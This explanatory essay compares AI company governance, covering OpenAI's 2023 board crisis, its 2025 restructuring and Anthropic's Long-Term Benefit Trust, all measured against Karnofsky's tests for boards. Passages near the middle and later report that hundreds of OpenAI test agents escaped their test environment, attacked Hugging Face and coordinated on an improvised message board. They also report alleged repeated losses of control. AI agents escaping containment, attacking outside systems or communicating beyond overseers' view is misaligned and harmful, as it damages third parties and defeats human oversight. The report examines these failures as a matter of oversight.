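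Some employees signed the letter for reasons other than confidence in Altman. According to a trial report carried by Sarkariforms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Some of her colleagues also had a financial reason, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. The outcome looked uncertain from inside the company. When Altman texted Murati during those days to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026).

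Losing 700 of 770 people would have far exceeded Karnofsky's threshold of half the workforce. The danger therefore falls under the duty he gives directors to watch for irreversible risks, though he doesn't mention that dismissing a chief executive might cause it. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". To write the kind of crisis plan Karnofsky recommends, they would at least have had to consider how staff and Microsoft would respond.

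They also disagreed about how bad a collapse would be. Sutskever recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner answering that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. He thought she could be right in some extreme circumstances, but not in these. Toner's answer makes sense as a reading of the mission, since OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit humanity and its survival is a means to that end, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs were at stake. That weekend the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei being on the call about it. He did not mention any involvement by Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband.

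Many observers concluded that the board had done its duty and been overpowered. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* treats the episode as proof that the nonprofit was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Others emphasised the directors' mistakes. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors gave the public one phrase about candour and no examples, so employees had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him.

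Both accounts are partly right, but the directors' mistakes do more to explain why they lost so quickly. If they had explained the firing more fully, had a successor ready and had some support among senior staff, they might have kept enough employees to hold out. They would still have faced Microsoft's offer and the employees' financial interests, which they didn't control.

### Who cited the essay afterwards

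There is little sign that Karnofsky's essay influenced the debate about OpenAI. The clearest link is a comment under the copy on LessWrong, an online forum, that calls the essay "relevant in 2023 because of a certain board-related brouhaha". The comment almost certainly refers to the OpenAI crisis, although it does not name the company.

An undated guide to setting up a nonprofit board, compiled for an AI policy organisation, draws on the essay much more. It repeats Hoffman's traffic lights and several of Karnofsky's thresholds, and presents his narrow view of a director's job alongside other advice, including BoardSource's that directors should also set an organisation's long-term direction. The compiler treats the essay as practical advice for a new organisation and does not use it to explain the events at OpenAI.

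Commentators on the crisis reached similar conclusions, apparently without drawing on Karnofsky, so their articles are not evidence that his essay had any influence. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written that week, says the board "botched its role badly" but warns against blaming nonprofit governance in general too quickly. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* criticises explaining the crisis through personalities and argues that good governance should reduce surprises.

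## Who can check the overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic now

OpenAI still has a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the company beneath it. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, and a small group of trustees elects most of its directors. Karnofsky's four tests (power, engagement, responsibility and accountability) can be applied to both OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trustees. But his essay predates both arrangements, and the companies' critics don't frame their arguments in his terms, so any conclusion drawn from the tests is an inference from his argument, not his own opinion.

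### How OpenAI's nonprofit nearly gave up control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The new company would run itself, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Karnofsky expects directors to guard a board's powers, but OpenAI's directors were considering giving up the nonprofit's control of the business.

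The attorneys general of California and Delaware both supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, because it is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked them to intervene. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. LAist reported that the Foundation held about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in exchange for not objecting, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that had opposed the original plan. The two states' terms are nearly the same.

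### What the Foundation can do

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the Foundation's powers. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that carry votes for directors. The Foundation's board can still choose to give up its controlling shares.

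The two boards have mostly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* names eight Foundation directors at the time of the restructuring, including Altman. Seven of them also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum bars him from the company's board while he holds that post. In July 2026 the Foundation added two people to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY.

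The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the Foundation. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed to its board Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and had once shared a house with Karnofsky. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment probably meets the condition, though the memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, and Christiano was not one when OpenAI signed it.

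If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. These nine see the company's papers and hear its managers, which is an advantage over 2023, when the directors complained that they knew too little. But if the company's board protected a failing chief executive, the Foundation's directors would mostly have to overrule themselves. On the same assumption, dismissing Altman would take five of the company board's nine votes. He is the only employee among the nine, whereas half the directors in 2023 worked for OpenAI.

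The Safety and Security Committee has the most specific powers. It reviews how the company develops and releases its models, and it can require safety measures or halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

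By Karnofsky's standard, this makes responsibility clearer. Before the crisis, the whole board was responsible for safety, so any director could wait for another to act. Now a specific committee with a named chair is responsible for it.

### Whether the Foundation's control is real

Critics of the restructuring told CalMatters that the Foundation's control was only nominal and that the company could end up making the decisions. Not For Private Gain has since reviewed the conditions one by one. In September 2026 it found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The safety committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company whose models change every few months. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right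 or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

The directors' independence is also in doubt. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

The critics' most serious example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Staff had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May but did not understand what it meant. The incident shows that the company's monitoring failed. It is weaker evidence against the Foundation, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether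 managers had told the safety committee about the warning signs. If they had not, the committee had the same problem as the directors of 2023, who depended on management for information.

OpenAI's answer rests mainly on the Foundation's formal power to appoint every company director and replace them at any time. The company did not answer CalMatters' request for more detail about the safeguards. The best evidence in its favour comes from Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said the committee's requests for more information had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. A purely nominal overseer would not have achieved these delays. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and outsiders do not know how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so they cannot tell how the company would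 react to a veto that threatened its revenue.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, weakened OpenAI's case at the same trial. When asked about safety researchers at the nonprofit, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation can oversee the company without its own research laboratory, but it needs people who can tell whether the company's account of its safety work is accurate. Few directors could do that in their spare time.

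OpenAI's restructuring did little to reduce the pressures that defeated the board in 2023. Employees can still threaten to leave, and the company still depends on outside capital. The Foundation's directors have clearer rights than their predecessors, but no public dispute has yet tested whether they could carry out a decision that staff and investors opposed.

### The attorneys general

Karnofsky's claim that only the board can reliably hold a chief executive accountable leaves out state attorneys general. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. A charity's beneficiaries usually have no vote and little ability to sue, so the attorney general acts for them.

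The reversal of OpenAI's original plan is good evidence that this check can work. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated for a year and a half by the time the restructuring closed, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His office could threaten to oppose the transaction in court, which would have alarmed investors. Few people who write to a charity's board have similar leverage.

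The memorandum requires senior company staff to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee to be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights. Bonta may hire experts to review such a decision and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

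An attorney general is still no substitute for a good board. Bonta cannot appoint OpenAI's directors or dismiss Altman for being a poor chief executive. The notice period gives him time to object, but if the Foundation went ahead anyway, he would need a court to stop it. Courts enforce legal duties, so he probably could not act on an honest, lawful mistake about when to release a model. He also answers to the voters of one state, while OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity.

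Some Californians think Bonta asked for too little. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation urged him to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. In a later appeal published by the Economic Security Project, a coalition cited the prospect of a public offering and asked Bonta to revisit the agreement and check whether the OpenAI Foundation's governance provided independent oversight. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the offering.

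California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on unfair competition and public nuisance, claims he could bring against an ordinary business. It does not list the charity supervision law among the statutes he is suing under, and its opening pages do not mention the 2025 memorandum. So the lawsuit does not, on its face, seek to enforce the restructuring conditions. The conditions could still matter as evidence, because California's unfair competition law covers many kinds of unlawful business practices.

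The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas largely with public material. If this is true, the attorney general faces the same difficulty Karnofsky describes for directors, because the people he is investigating control most of the information. He can use subpoenas and lawyers to get it, but he learned of the problem after the damage had occurred.

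### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. It explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic created the trust to help fill that gap. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust began with one of five board seats and was to gain more in stages until it chose a majority.

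It now has the right to fill four of seven seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one vacancy as of late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
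- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves, as the directors of an ordinary nonprofit do. They consult Anthropic first, which seems to conflict with Karnofsky's wish to keep a chief executive from influencing the choice of overseers. But consultation gives the company less power than a veto would, and trustees who have never worked there may need its help to find suitable people.

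The trust acts mainly through the directors it elects. Anthropic's share filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees receive advance notice of some major corporate actions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can even stop company decisions, but calls it opaque.

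One of the trust's four board seats was empty in October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that the chief executive broke ties under the company charter then in force. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others on their own until the trust filled the seat. OpenAI's board had also left seats empty before November 2023, but those vacancies made it easier to act against the chief executive.

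### The founders, the staff and the stockholders

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Before that, it gave its seven co-founders a new share to hold together, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed for the sale. The founders use this share to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. If most founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

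Karnofsky saw shareholders' power to replace directors as an advantage of company boards, but Anthropic's public shareholders lack that power. According to the filing, they will generally be unable to affect any vote, so the trustees and the founders have to hold the board to account.

The founders and the trust can also check each other. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes a special rule for one of the trust's four directors. If the trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees. The trust can fill its other three seats freely, but those are not a majority of the seven-seat board. In a serious conflict, the staff could therefore decide whether the trust controls the board.

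OpenAI's employees had no such vote in 2023 and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's rule gives employees a formal role that might settle a dispute without a mass resignation. But Anthropic's employees own shares and work for the managers whom the trust may want to restrain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. He adds that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research, which supports this second point. They would need that expertise less if the directors they chose had it or could hire people who did.

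Stockholders may be able to change the trust itself. Anthropic describes "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust in the company charter of autumn 2026, and inferred that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. The new share structure may also have changed the required majority.

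Anthropic included the failsafe because the trust is an experiment and may need correcting. An overseer nobody can remove is also a danger. Fortune (2026) gives the example of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board took political positions that hurt its owner, Unilever. States sold almost $1 billion of pension investments in response. But stockholders would be most tempted to use the failsafe when the trust was costing them money, which is when the trust is supposed to be useful.

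Anthropic says the trust is a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trust's right to choose most directors supports this claim and is much stronger than the advisory role many companies give their ethics committees, but no public conflict has tested that right. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. The same question applies to OpenAI's safety committee.

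Karnofsky's public work since 2023 has dealt more with the rules AI companies should follow than with their boards. At the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, he argued for "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to have specific protections in place if its models reach a dangerous level of ability. An overseer needs less knowledge to check such a promise than to judge a chief executive's whole performance, so these commitments could reduce the harm from overseers' low engagement. Someone must still have the power and the will to act when a company breaks its commitments.

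| | OpenAI in November 2023 | OpenAI now | Anthropic now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive but could not make it last | The Foundation appoints all company directors, and its safety committee can halt releases; untested against staff and investors | The trust elects four of seven directors, but a staff vote can block its choice for one seat |
| Engagement | Low, and directors complained of poor information | Directors on both boards see more, but they are part-time and have no known oversight staff | Trustees are part-time and rely mostly on the directors they elect |
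| Responsibility | Shared by the whole board | Clear for safety, less clear where directors serve on both boards | Trustees choose most directors; the board judges the chief executive |
| Accountability | Only fellow directors could remove a director | Attorneys general can go to court over breaches of legal duties or the 2025 conditions | Trustees choose their successors; a large majority of stockholders may be able to change the trust |
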